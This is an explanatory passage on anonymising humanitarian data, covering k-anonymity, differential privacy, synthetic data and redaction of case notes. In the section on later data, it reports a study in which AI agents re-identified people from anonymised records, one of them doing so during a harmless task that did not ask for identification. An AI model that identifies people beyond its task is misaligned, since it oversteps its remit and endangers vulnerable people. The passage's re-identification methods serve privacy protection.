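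Those seven columns allow about 7.3 million combinations of values, so most households share theirs with few others. In the original table, 3,255 households have a unique combination, 4,599 fail 3-anonymity, and 5,873 fail 5-anonymity. sdcMicro calculates 6,952 expected re-identifications, a global risk of 99.24%.

That figure is almost certainly too high. An attacker who finds five matching rows has at best a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. By this reasoning, the counts above give a global risk of at most about 65%. The sampling weights are the likely cause of the error, since some are as low as 0.146 even though each row must represent at least one household. Survey teams often rescale weights so that they average one, and software that treats these weights as household counts will underestimate how many other households match each one. The example illustrates the steps well,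 but its percentages are a poor benchmark for other tables.

The guide next puts ages into ten-year bands and household sizes into bands of five. That leaves about 206,000 possible combinations, and the global risk falls to 24.90%, or 1,744 expected re-identifications. sdcMicro then deletes as few individual values as it can to make the table 3-anonymous, counting a blank as a match for any value. This lowers the risk to 3.93%, or 275 households, which is still above the Centre's 3% limit for publication on HDX.

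A table of this size that just met the limit would still expose about 210 households to an attacker who tried them all. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Read the Assessment Results* warns that a low average risk can hide a few people whose individual risk is high. 3-anonymity is also a fairly loose standard for a public file. *AI-Assisted Statistical Disclosure Control with sdcMicro* (Templ, 2026) gives k = 5 as common practice for public files and suggests k = 3 for restricted-access files.

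### Who loses detail

sdcMicro deletes 1,105 values, or about 2% of the entries in the seven columns. Most of them are districts. About 13% of households no longer have one, which is a serious loss for anyone who needs to compare districts. Only 123 households lose their ethnicity, less than 2% of the total, but the loss falls almost entirely on minorities.

| Ethnolinguistic group | Households | Ethnicity deleted | Share deleted |
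|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 6,545 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Tajik | 45 | 6 | 13% |
| Uzbek | 45 | 14 | 31% |
| Baloch | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| Kyrgyz | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Pamiri | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| All groups except Arab | 460 | 122 | 27% |

Small groups are the most exposed because a rare value makes almost any combination that includes it rare. The table covers 23 districts, so an average district has about 285 Arab households and two Baloch ones. Once an attacker knows that a family is Baloch and where it lives, one more detail will usually single it out. Deleting the rare value is the fix that removes the least data, since a Pamiri household with a blank for ethnicity may match dozens of Arab ones. *A-COMPASS* (2026), a paper on the theory of anonymity, describes the same practice for ages over 80. The analyst can set sdcMicro to avoid deleting values from the ethnicity column, but it will then have to delete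 more from the others.

The blanks also reveal information. No ethnicity was missing from the original table, so a household with a blank is 99% likely to belong to a minority. Cohen (2022) proves a more general weakness in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*. If a method coarsens data in fixed steps and never more than necessary, an attacker can sometimes use that limit to recover the lost detail. The proofs hold even when the analyst treats every column as a quasi-identifier.

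A model trained on the treated table cannot identify any household as Pamiri. If Pamiri families are poor for different reasons than the Arab majority, such as living far from any market, the model will score them by patterns it learned from that majority, and some may wrongly lose aid. Many programs drop rows with blanks, which here would remove at least 13% of households. Others treat "missing" as a single category, which groups Pamiri, Kyrgyz and Baloch families together. The agency cannot easily discover the problem afterwards, because it would need the deleted column to compare error rates between groups.

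Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, anonymised three US benchmark data sets to different degrees and compared models trained on each version. In one data set, the model had to predict who earned a high income. When trained on the original data, it correctly identified high earners at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between men and women. With k-anonymity at k = 100, the gap was nearly 80 points. The test was harsh, because every column except income counted as a quasi-identifier and the software could delete up to a fifth of the rows. Deleting more rows didn't consistently widen or narrow the gaps. The researchers suggest a k of about 10 as a compromise. None of their data comes from aid work, though other researchers have studied how k-anonymity affects aid targeting in Togo.

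An agency that knows what a table is for can choose which details to remove. UNHCR would normally have grouped ages before publishing its nutrition surveys, but nutritionists need a child's age in years and months to judge malnutrition. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2019) reports that UNHCR kept the exact ages and removed the dates of birth and the survey date instead. If UNHCR had removed only the dates of birth, anyone could have calculated a child's month of birth from the age and the survey date. UNHCR judged the remaining risk acceptable.

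### How HDX screens uploads

The same guidance note shows how rarely treatment led to publication in the early years. Between the beginning of 2018 and August 2019, the Centre assessed 59 data sets and found 38 too risky to publish. Contributors agreed to treatment for 14 of these, which brought the risk of all 14 down to the 5% limit used at the time. Only five became public, and the other nine ended up private or off the platform, perhaps because they had lost too much detail to be worth publishing. The Centre had by then lowered its limit to 3%.

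Contributors state at upload whether a file contains microdata. Under OCHA's *HDX Terms of Service*, nobody can download such a file until OCHA has assessed the risk. According to Pouye and Sahlu, staff clear a file if its global risk is below 3%, and also look for individuals at unusually high risk. If they don't clear it, they discuss with the contributor whether to treat the data or restrict access. If the contributor doesn't reply for a month, OCHA makes the file private, then deletes it after another month.

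Contributors may not know that a file is sensitive, so HDX also scans uploads automatically. It first used Google's Data Loss Prevention service, which looks for patterns such as phone numbers and for words on a list. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Introducing DLP* describes six rounds of tests on 70 sensitive and 70 harmless data sets. The service flagged the names of refugee camps as surnames, and its location detector missed GPS coordinates. The Centre added 12 detectors of its own, including ones for disabilities, religions and coordinates.

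Word lists can't account for context, such as whether a hospital's coordinates lie in a war zone. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) worked with OCHA's experts on a language model that looks up the country's information sharing protocol and judges the table against it. They tested the method on nine invented tables with sensitive content and a set of harmless tables from HDX, chosen to be difficult. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, caught all nine sensitive tables, and its precision score implies four false alarms. Without the protocols, it also caught all nine but raised about ten false alarms. Nine tables are too few to show how often the method would miss sensitive data among thousands of uploads.

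A version of this approach now appears to be in use. TRL Lab's *Working with the United Nations on detecting sensitive data in humainitarian datasets* reports that Telkamp left for the UN in 2025 to build the methods into HDX. Under OCHA's current terms, one or more language models scan public data sets, and a manual check follows. The data for this scan stays on UN servers and doesn't reach third parties. But under another clause, possibly left over from the older system, every uploaded spreadsheet still goes to Google's service, which doesn't keep the data.

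Language models can also help with the treatment itself. Templ describes an assistant, now part of sdcMicro, that uses a language model to suggest quasi-identifiers and ways to treat them. The model receives the names, types and categories of the columns, but never the rows. sdcMicro tests each suggestion and scores the loss of detail, and a person accepts or rejects the result. According to sdcMicro's documentation, column names and categories can themselves be sensitive. A column called "Survivor of trafficking" would reveal a good deal to an outside company about the people in the table. Agencies can rename such columns or run a model on their own machines.

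Nobody has yet systematically compared the assistant's choices with those of experts. In Templ's worked example, the model chooses columns such as wall material, water supply and sex as quasi-identifiers but omits age, which the user adds by hand. In the Hargeisa table, the risk was 5% without age and 57% with it.

### Harm without identification

Even if nobody can tell which row is Amina's, people can still learn something about her if every row that could be hers has the same value, as with income in the coarsened table. A stricter rule called l-diversity prevents this by requiring at least l different values of the sensitive column among the rows that share a combination. Meeting this rule means removing more detail, and sdcMicro's assistant doesn't yet use it as a target.

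Harm to a whole group is harder to prevent. A table with no realistic risk of re-identification might show that 70% of Tavi-speaking households in the Northern district have a relative in detention. A militia could take this as proof that Tavi speakers support its enemies and, without needing any names, stop every one of them at its checkpoints. The harm would also reach families who refused the interview or were never asked, so Amina could not have avoided it by withholding consent.

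Pouye and Sahlu use the term demographically identifiable information for data that lets someone classify, identify or track groups by ethnicity, religion, location and similar traits. Disclosure control is not designed to stop such inferences, as the Centre acknowledges in a footnote to its 2019 guidance. It could hardly do so, because people publish statistics to learn about groups. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) points out that useful statistics inherently improve guesses about individuals. No value of k removes the finding about Tavi speakers without badly damaging the table. A model trained on the table can apply the pattern to people who were never in it.

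HDX's terms ban data that could put groups at risk, even if it identifies nobody. The ban is difficult to enforce because, as the Centre for Humanitarian Data admits, such data is harder to spot than personal data. Somebody who knows the conflict has to judge each table. To reduce the risk, an agency can publish figures for a whole province instead of a district, delay publication until the front line has moved, or leave out ethnicity. Any of these steps may also prevent food aid organisations from seeing that a minority is going hungry.

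### Later data, repeated releases and wide tables

An analyst chooses quasi-identifiers once, based on what an attacker might know at the time. In the teaching example, the analyst leaves 63 of the 70 columns unchanged, assuming that no attacker can use them. If a population register leaks two years later, or a neighbour remembers which family lost its goats, that assumption fails. By then the agency can't withdraw the table, because others have copied it. Bots now make many of those copies. HDX's unique users more than quadrupled in 2025, to 5.8 million, which the Centre attributes to traffic from AI-related bots.

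Matching a table to outside information used to take skill and patience. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether AI agents could do it by combining clues in anonymised records with other information about people. When asked to re-identify people, GPT-5 named the right person in 19 of 20 cases. Claude 4.5 did so in 16 of 20 cases, even though it had been given a harmless task that didn't call for identifying anyone. Stronger models have since replaced both. An aid worker who asks an agent with web access to explain an odd row in a survey could therefore get a name back. People in a remote camp are partly protected because they leave fewer traces online than most, but local officials and militias have their own lists that could be matched to the table.

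Two tables that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose one agency publishes a 3-anonymous health table in which the three rows that fit Amina list tuberculosis, HIV and epilepsy. A second agency surveys the same camp and publishes a 3-anonymous table that groups people differently. In that table, the three rows that fit her list HIV, malaria and diabetes. Only HIV appears in both sets of rows, so anyone who knows that Amina is in both tables learns her diagnosis. Neither agency can detect the problem by checking only its own table.

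The danger grows if rows keep the same code from one release to the next, because an attacker can then assemble a person's history. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026) describes a method for following displaced people through their phones. The method needs such codes, so the paper classes its data as pseudonymised. It cites research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people. The method's published results are daily totals for whole municipalities, with the smallest counts left out.

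Wide tables are probably the most common difficulty, since each added column multiplies the number of possible combinations of values. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any data set. The Hargeisa table has 180 columns, and 3-anonymity required deleting 56% of the ages even with only five of them as quasi-identifiers. An analyst who acknowledged that an attacker might know 20 columns would have little left to publish, so it is tempting to assume that the attacker knows less.

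### Access instead of publication

The usual response is to stop publishing detailed tables and to control who gets them. Statistical offices already work this way. According to sdcTools' *Microdata*, a public file has to rely on disclosure control alone, while a research file is treated less but carries restrictions such as a licence. The Humanitarian User Group considers this distinction essential for aid, because a table safe enough for the public has lost too much detail for analysing vulnerability or calibrating the scorecards that agencies use to select recipients. Developers of targeting models need the same detail.

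HDX offers a version of this called HDX Connect. The public sees only a description of the data set, and registered users can ask the contributor for access. If the contributor agrees, it sends them the data without going through HDX. Before sharing a table, the contributor can ask who wants it and why, remove columns the applicant doesn't need, and require a signed agreement. This also gives the contributor some control over repeated releases if someone keeps a record of who has received what.

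A signed agreement will restrain a university that values its reputation, but it won't stop a thief or a government that orders the recipient to hand over the file. Each approved request creates another copy on someone else's computer. Small local charities may also lack the staff to write a convincing application, even when they know the population best. An agency can avoid extra copies by keeping the table and running analyses for others on its own machines. The Humanitarian User Group favours a similar arrangement, in which organisations sign a research agreement and interpret finished tabulations together. Someone still has to check the results before they are released, because an outsider with enough exact answers about small groups can reconstruct individual rows.

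## Differential privacy and synthetic data

Suppose an agency keeps its beneficiary data private and only answers questions about it. One analyst asks how many households in Sarel camp have a relative in detention and gets the answer 40. Another asks the same question but leaves out Tavi-speaking households of nine headed by a woman of 34, and gets 39. Each answer is harmless alone, but anyone who sees both and knows that only Amina's household fits that description learns that she has a relative in detention. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to the answers to limit what they can reveal about any one person.

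### The definition

Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, define it as follows. A randomised method A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of tables X and X′ that differ in one person's row, and for every set E of possible results,

P(A(X) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(X′) ∈ E) + δ

P means probability, and ∈ means "falls in". X might be the agency's real table, X′ the same table with different answers in Amina's row, and E the set of published counts above 40. The formula then requires a count above 40 to be almost as likely with either version of her row. The number ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, e is a constant of about 2.718, and δ (delta) allows a small extra difference. Analysts usually set δ below one divided by the number of people in the table, because a method that published one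 row at random would otherwise satisfy the formula.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The table below assumes that δ is zero and that an attacker at first thinks there is a 50% chance that Amina has a relative in detention.

| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities (e^ε) | Highest certainty the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
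| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 99.9% |

These limits hold no matter what else the attacker knows or later learns, so the analyst doesn't have to guess which columns could identify people, as k-anonymity requires.

Differential privacy limits only what Amina's own row adds. If a militia draws conclusions about her from a finding about Tavi speakers as a group, that is not a breach under the definition of differential privacy.

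Privacy losses add up across releases. If an agency publishes a count every month at ε = 0.5 and Amina is in all of them, the total after a year is 6, which could raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to 99.8%. An agency therefore needs a total budget for ε and has to stop answering questions when that budget runs out. Losses also add up across relatives. In a table with one row per person, a family of nine has nine rows, so the limit on the privacy loss for a fact they all share is nine times ε. But once the noise has been added, nobody can weaken the guarantee by rounding the results, combining them or training a model on them.

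### Forty households and four

An agency can protect a published count of displaced households by adding noise to it from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is symmetric. One household changes the count by at most 1, so the noise should have a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is then √2/ε, or about 2.8 households at ε = 0.5.

In a district with 40 displaced households, the published figure will be off by four or more about one time in seven, but a planner who sees 36 or 44 will order much the same number of tents. In a village with four displaced households, an error that size makes the count zero or less, or eight or more. The village's figure will be wrong by at least half more than a third of the time.

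The noise is the same size in both places because it has to hide the presence of one household in each. Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, as they do when an analyst deletes rare values. The five Pamiri households in the sdcMicro practice table could easily be reported as two or eight.

### Tracking movement in epidemics and battles

*Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response* (Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock, 2023) tests whether such noise would change decisions. It uses records from mobile phone operators in Afghanistan and Rwanda, which show the tower that handled each call. The method counts a trip when someone calls from one district and next calls or texts from another.

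For each day, the algorithm counts the trips between every pair of regions. It adds Laplace noise with scale T/ε to each count, rounds the result, and replaces anything below 15 with zero. T is the number of one person's trips that the noise must hide. The main tests used T = 1, which hides any single trip. To hide all of a person's trips, an agency chooses a higher T and randomly drops the excess trips of anyone who made more than T, but the noise grows in proportion to T.

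In the first test, a simulated epidemic spread along the trips that 7 million Afghan subscribers made over 305 days in 2020. Officials in the simulation restricted a region on any day when the model estimated that at least 20% of its people were infected. The researchers compared the restrictions that the noisy data would have triggered with those from the original data. These are the results at ε = 0.5:

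| Where the epidemic begins | Province decisions that stay the same | District decisions that stay the same | Needed district restrictions that the noisy data also triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | 99% | 91% | 80% |
| A random region | 97% | 79% | 53% |
| Hirat | 96% | 72% | 35% |

Using the noisy data changed at most 4% of decisions about provinces but up to 28% of those about districts. Even 72% agreement overstates how well the noisy data worked for districts, because they need no restrictions on most days. When the epidemic began in Hirat, officials using the noisy data would have missed about two thirds of the restrictions they would have imposed using the original data, and about two thirds of those they did impose would have been in the wrong place or on the wrong day.

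Kohli and colleagues explain that Hirat does worse than Kabul because fewer people travel from it, so noise and the cut-off at 15 affect its counts more. The cut-off probably causes much of the error, because at ε = 1 the typical noise is only 1.4 trips, yet the noisy data triggers only 45% of the needed restrictions. An agency could lower the cut-off without weakening the formal guarantee, but more small counts that are only noise would then appear.

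The second test concerned aid after sudden violence or disaster. During the battle of Kunduz in 2015, the original data showed 49,994 trips to other provinces in the week after the heaviest day of fighting, and the noisy data showed 48,725. An agency sending aid to the three regions that received the most people would have chosen the same ones from either dataset about 90% of the time, by province or by district. After the 2008 Lake Kivu earthquake in Rwanda, the choices matched 95% of the time for districts and 100% for the smaller sectors. Finding the largest flows is easier than following an epidemic through hundreds of small ones. But the totals were always too low because the cut-off removes small flows, which may include people fleeing to remote villages.

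The protection in these tests was weaker than ε = 0.5 suggests, because that figure covers only one trip. Over the 305 days, the average subscriber made 14 trips between provinces, for a total privacy loss of 7, and 52 trips between districts, for a total of 26. Kohli and colleagues write that a loss of 7 lets an attacker learn at most seven times more, but under the definition the limit is e^7, or about 1,100 times. People who travel most, such as traders or families who flee repeatedly, get the weakest guarantee. In the week around Kunduz, the average total loss was much lower, at 0.13 for provinces and 0.87 for districts.

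The researchers also attacked the published matrices to see whether they could tell if a particular person's trips were included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.62 to 0.63 on the original data, which is a small leak. Adding noise lowered the score by 3% at most, and in some cases not at all.

There is no agreed way to choose ε. Kohli and colleagues suggest starting from the largest error a programme can tolerate. If an agency wants 95% confidence that a count is off by no more than α, it needs

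ε ≥ 3T / (α + 0.5)

where 3 is the rounded value of −ln(0.05). An error of up to ten trips requires an ε of about 0.29. To get the village with four displaced households right to within one, the agency would need an ε of 2. It should work this out on older data, since a choice of ε that depends on the current data can itself leak information.

### Why the guarantee conflicts with choosing individuals

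All these uses concern totals, but a targeting model has to predict whether Amina in particular is poor enough to receive aid, and differential privacy is designed to prevent that kind of inference about an individual.

Suppose a phone operator gives an agency a noisy copy of its records, and the agency uses the copy to decide who gets cash. Amina's real record would qualify her, but a different record in her row would not. Let γ (gamma) be the probability that the noise leaves a decision unchanged. With the real record, the agency pays her with a probability of at least γ. With the other record, it pays her by mistake with a probability of at most 1 − γ. If δ is zero, the definition then requires

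γ ≤ e^ε × (1 − γ)

At ε = 0.5, the agency cannot guarantee more than 62% accuracy for every such decision, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. At ε = 1, the limit is 73%. The same limits apply to an attacker, because both want to learn about one person from the same data. To guarantee 99% accuracy, the agency would need an ε of at least 4.6, which would also allow an attacker to be nearly certain.

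Kohli and Blumenstock loosen the definition to get around this. They treat each person's row as a point whose coordinates are numbers such as night-time calls, and scale the rows so that no two points are more than 2 apart. Their version, (B, ε, δ)-targeted differential privacy, keeps the original inequality but applies it only to pairs of tables in which the changed row moves by no more than B:

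‖Xᵢ − X′ᵢ‖ ≤ B

Here Xᵢ is person i's row, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. At B = 2, this is the standard definition. At a small B, an attacker may be unable to tell whether Amina made 10 or 12 calls at night but could still learn that she didn't make 200. A targeting model can use the same large differences to separate poor people from better-off ones.

The algorithm first expands each record to 10,000 columns by multiplying it by a table of random values of −1, 0 and 1, then adds noise. It measures how the original columns vary together, adding noise again, and uses that pattern to return the records to their original number of columns. Each person ends up with one noisy row, and similar people tend to remain similar. The method must not delete people, because they would lose their chance of aid, or invent them, because money would be allocated to people who don't exist.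 The noise is proportional to B, so at B = 0.25 it is an eighth of what the standard definition requires.

### Phone records and cash aid in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo used phone records to choose recipients for Novissi, a cash programme for people who had lost income in the pandemic. It had no current data on who was poor in rural areas. Researchers surveyed a sample of subscribers about their consumption and trained a model to predict it from their phone use. The government used the original records without adding noise.

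Kohli and Blumenstock simulated what would have happened with protected records. They described each of 4,201 surveyed subscribers by ten features of their phone use and selected the 29% with the lowest predicted consumption. They then scaled the errors up to Togo's 4.95 million adults.

| Records used for targeting | Additional poor people excluded | Protection against distinguishing attacks |
|---|---|---|
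| Original | None (baseline) | 0% |
| Targeted differential privacy, B = 0.25, ε ≈ 4 | 2,000 | 6.66% |
| Standard differential privacy, ε ≈ 4 | 115,000 | 83.5% |
| k-anonymity, k = 2 | 240,000 | Not measured |

Standard differential privacy lowered accuracy by 4.7%, and k-anonymity lowered it by 9.7%. With these losses, the two methods would wrongly exclude a further 8% and 17%, respectively, of the about 1.4 million adults in the poorest 29%. Because the number of places is fixed, someone better off would take the place of each person wrongly excluded. The test put k-anonymity at a disadvantage by treating every column as a quasi-identifier.

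The 2,000 extra exclusions under the targeted version look like a very small increase. They correspond to fewer than two people in the survey sample, so the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Even so, the gap between 2,000 and 115,000 is too large for chance to explain easily.

The targeted version's protection depends on the attack. It scored only 12.6% lower than the standard version against singling-out attacks, where someone tries to isolate one person's row, and only 3.4% lower against attribute inference attacks, where someone who knows part of a record tries to fill in the rest. But these scores come from particular attacks that the researchers ran, and a better attack could lower them. In a distinguishing attack, someone compares two possible records for a person and works out which is more likely to be real. The score for this attack is derived mathematically from the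 algorithm and is a guaranteed minimum, so 6.66% is the most informative figure in the table.

The formal guarantee is weak too. Kohli and Blumenstock prove that multiplying ε by 2/B converts a targeted guarantee into a standard one. For the Togo settings the result is about 32, which allows one probability to be 79 trillion times the other. The same conversion raises δ to 1, and any method then satisfies the standard definition, including publishing the original table. The algorithm may protect records better than this worst case, but an agency shouldn't tell people that their records have "differential privacy" without explaining B.

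More noise does not always give more protection. In a parallel test on loan applicants in Nigeria, the targeted version at B = 0.1 protected against attribute inference 9% better than the standard version. An agency may therefore have to decide which attack it most wants to prevent, as well as how much accuracy to give up.

### Who should choose B

Kohli and Blumenstock propose that the data holder and the programme's officials choose the balance between privacy and accuracy together, considering the data, the law and humanitarian standards. Officials have a reason to favour accuracy, because evaluators can count exclusion errors, while a leak may harm people years later without anyone tracing it to the programme. The data holder may worry about its reputation, but neither it nor the officials bear the harm from a leak.

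The people in the records don't all have the same interests. A mother who can't feed her children may accept weak protection for her call history in return for a better chance of cash. A journalist on the same network will never qualify for the programme, so gains nothing from an accurate model, and may have an unusual calling pattern that small values of B do little to hide. Both should have representatives in the impact assessment, and the agency should publish the resulting values of B and ε. Where a hostile government or armed group could obtain the records, Marelli's precautionary rule would favour a large B, or not using phone data at all.

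Before choosing B, the agency should ask whether it needs the records. Kohli and Blumenstock mention a design for when the agency can share its survey answers through a secure protocol. The agency and the phone operator jointly train a model with noise, then apply it to the original phone records to predict who is poor. If the operator applied the model itself and returned only a list of eligible people, no call histories would leave its computers. The list would still reveal who is poor, but the agency needs to know that to pay them.

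### Synthetic records of trafficking victims

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. A program learns the patterns in a real table, such as which nationalities and kinds of exploitation occur together, and generates new rows with similar patterns. The synthetic table isn't safe merely because its rows don't have to correspond to real people. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* warns that without differential privacy there is no formal privacy guarantee, and a generator may have memorised parts of the original data.

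The best-known example in aid work comes from the Counter Trafficking Data Collaborative, which the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM) runs with several charities to combine case records on trafficking victims. *Design of a Privacy-Preserving Data Platform for Collaboration Against Human Trafficking* (Edge, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that Microsoft and IOM developed for publishing these records. The Collaborative had previously used k-anonymity with k = 11 on age, gender and citizenship. This removed 40% of the records, and staff also withheld many columns.

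The designers were mainly concerned about a trafficker who knows his victims and how he exploited them. Even without her name, he could recognise a victim from a rare combination of details and infer that she spoke to caseworkers and perhaps to the police. He might then take revenge on her or her family.

To prevent this, the first version of the software builds each synthetic record from a real one. It copies details such as age band, citizenship and type of exploitation in random order, and stops when the next detail would create a combination that fewer than k real people share. It then combines the leftover details into further records under the same rule. Every combination in the published table therefore describes at least k real victims. In one example with k = 10, a user narrows the data down to a single synthetic record of a Ukrainian man in debt bondage in Russia, but at least ten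 real men match it.

This rule removes rare combinations of details from the synthetic data. The software also leaves out any single detail that fewer than k people share. Suppose the files describe four men from a small country whom traffickers forced to work on fishing boats. The country may appear in one synthetic record and the fishing boats in another, but never together. This prevents a trafficker from recognising the men, but it also prevents a coastguard from discovering the route.

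IOM released the first such data set in September 2021, with data on more than 156,000 victims. It did not use differential privacy, so it set no formal limit on what someone could learn by comparing successive releases. IOM added that protection in December 2022, in a data set on more than 17,000 victims and the people they accused. According to Microsoft, the newer software counts all short combinations of details, adds noise to the counts, and builds synthetic records from the noisy counts alone. Because later processing cannot weaken differential privacy, the records carry the same guarantee as the counts. The guarantee also covers overlapping releases, though the privacy losses add up. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the value of ε, which is needed to judge how strong the protection is.

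The software counts only short combinations because noise would overwhelm the counts for long ones. If an analyst added noise at ε = 0.5 to the count for every possible combination in the coarsened sdcMicro practice table, more than 75,000 empty combinations would appear to contain at least one household.

Even with short combinations, noise can create cases that never happened. Microsoft gives the example of police being sent to a trafficking route that nobody has observed. Its researchers adapted a method for counting word sequences in private text, which lets the publisher control how many false combinations appear. For *Towards synthetic data justice for development*, Ravn (2025) interviewed people who worked on the data sets. One said the team could reduce fabrication but not eliminate it.

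Synthetic records can also be wrong about common cases. In the 2025 release, Ravn looked up victims aged 39 to 47 whose exploitation had lasted 13 to 24 months. The table of noisy counts gave 795, while the synthetic records gave 524, about a third fewer. IOM publishes the counts alongside the records for this reason, and its dashboard shows how closely the two agree. A developer who trains a model on the synthetic records alone would build the error into the model. The release also has 257,969 rows for 222,852 survivors, so counting rows would overstate the number of people. Ravn attributes the extra rows to fabrication, but they could also come from splitting one person's details across several records.

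Some problems remain no matter how good the generator is. Victims in the worst conditions are often the least able to seek help, so they are missing from the original files and from any synthetic data based on them. Survivors can ask two of the contributing charities to remove their data, but this affects only future releases, since others have already downloaded the old ones. Ravn calls it "synthetic-washing" when trust in the privacy of synthetic data hides such questions, including how much influence Microsoft gains by designing the method.

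Newer tools make the technique easier to use. *dpmm* (2025) presents an open-source library that generates differentially private tables. It also notes that government agencies already use synthetic data to share censuses. Microsoft's researchers returned to tables in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026). The size of their datasets remains an obstacle for aid organisations. NVIDIA's *Data Synthesis*, the documentation for a commercial generator, says that differential privacy works best with at least 10,000 training records and that quality may fall sharply below that. The practice table, with about 7,000 households, would be too small, as would the files of most women's shelters. Small charities could pool their records, as the members of the Collaborative do, but someone would then have to hold all the original files in one place.

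## Anonymising case notes, interviews and messages

Coarsening and noise both work on columns, and a case note has none. In a table, every household answers the same questions, so an analyst can count how many others share Amina Daro's age, district and language. When people tell their own stories, each supplies a different set of quasi-identifiers, and nobody can calculate k for a detail that appears in only one file. Suppose Amina's caseworker writes this after a visit:

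> 12 May. Visited Amina Daro (0700 555 142), Block C, Sarel camp. Her husband ran the only pharmacy in Velin. Militiamen detained him at Karo checkpoint in March, two days after he treated men wounded at the bridge. His brother Sami now takes her ration card and hits her when she objects. She sleeps badly. She wants to move to her sister's, but the block leader is Sami's friend and would tell him where she went.

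The militia could identify the person without the name or phone number, because it remembers detaining a pharmacist after the fight at the bridge. Sami would recognise himself in the sentence about the ration card. But these details also make the note useful. The next caseworker can see from them that the move should be arranged without the block leader, and a researcher can see that treating the wounded can get a person detained.

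Real interviews can identify people even without names. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) includes a refugee's account that has no name in it but gives the narrator's district of birth, the size of the family farm, the father's post at a community dairy and the grandfather's seat in the national assembly. An official from that district could probably identify the family from the assembly seat alone.

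### Masking names and numbers

Pattern matching searches for text of a known shape. A rule such as "a zero followed by nine digits" catches Amina's phone number wherever it appears, but misses it if someone spells it out in words. Names have no fixed shape, so tools look for them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled examples marks people, places, organisations and dates. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines both methods. If it worked perfectly, it would turn the note into something like this:

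> DATE. Visited PERSON (PHONE), PLACE. Her husband ran the only pharmacy in PLACE. Militiamen detained him at PLACE in DATE, two days after he treated men wounded at the bridge. His brother PERSON now takes her ration card and hits her when she objects. She sleeps badly. She wants to move to her sister's, but the block leader is PERSON's friend and would tell him where she went.

The militia and Sami would still know whose story it is. But the caseworker has lost the dates, and in a longer file with several people called PERSON, she couldn't tell who hits whom. Separate labels help keep people distinct. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), which works with real case notes from a public service, describes replacing the client's name with its own label before masking everyone else, so that facts about the client stay attached to the client. An agency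 also already knows its clients' names, so it can search its notes for each one instead of relying on a model to spot it.

Anonymisation tools miss names and also mask too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), a study of online maths lessons, reports that Presidio missed 159 names. The original redaction had removed something that wasn't personal data, often a number, from almost 65% of the messages it changed. In a case file, the same mistake could delete a dose of medicine or the number of sacks a family received.

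In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured what an attacker can still learn after masking. They generated English texts about invented people whose traits follow US census data, ran 12 anonymisation tools on the texts, and had a language model infer whatever it could from the results. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough traits to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

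After Presidio processed the text, the model re-identified 41% of people when the original gave their details in a standard form, and 77% when the original used slang, odd formatting or partly hidden numbers. Presidio made almost no difference where the text only implied personal traits. The model re-identified 30% of people in those cases, compared with 32% from the untouched text.

Presidio misses most of the details that could do the most harm. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five tools on invented records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, such as religion, ethnicity, illness and criminal record, while two large language models found 74% and 77%. Presidio also found only 2% of shortened forms such as initials, which caseworkers often use. The language models' lead may be smaller on real notes, because generated text tends to state a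 religion or an illness very plainly, as Vats and colleagues acknowledge. Staff still have to decide whether to remove a diagnosis once a tool has found it, since a health programme may need it more than anything else in the file.

### Generalising and rewriting

Generalising replaces a detail with a broader one, as grouping ages does in a table. Someone working through Amina's note by hand might write:

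> In spring, I visited a woman in a camp in the Northern district. An armed group had detained her husband, a health worker, after he treated wounded people. A male relative takes her ration card and hits her when she objects. She sleeps badly. She wants to move in with family but fears someone in the camp would tell him.

This is much safer, though perhaps not safe enough if the militia detained only three health workers that spring. It also hides who in the camp poses the danger, so a caseworker who relied on this version might ask the block leader to help with the move. An agency should therefore keep the original, restrict access to the people who handle the case, and use treated versions only for research, training and other secondary purposes.

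Generalising by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) describes a system that runs on an organisation's own machines and replaces, rewrites or deletes each identifying detail. In two sets of interviews, the system found more than 91% of these details and was better than people at spotting the subtle ones. The themes and sentiment that analysts drew from the anonymised interviews were more than 94% similar to those from the originals.

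A rate of 91% sounds high, but an interview contains many details. If a text has ten and the system catches each with a probability of 0.91, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 61%

The calculation treats misses as independent. In practice they probably cluster, because a system that misses a village name once is likely to miss it every time.

Rewriting also introduces mistakes. The models in that study sometimes made things up, and the researchers had to filter their output. If a model softened "hits her" to "argues with her", readers wouldn't know that Amina was in danger.

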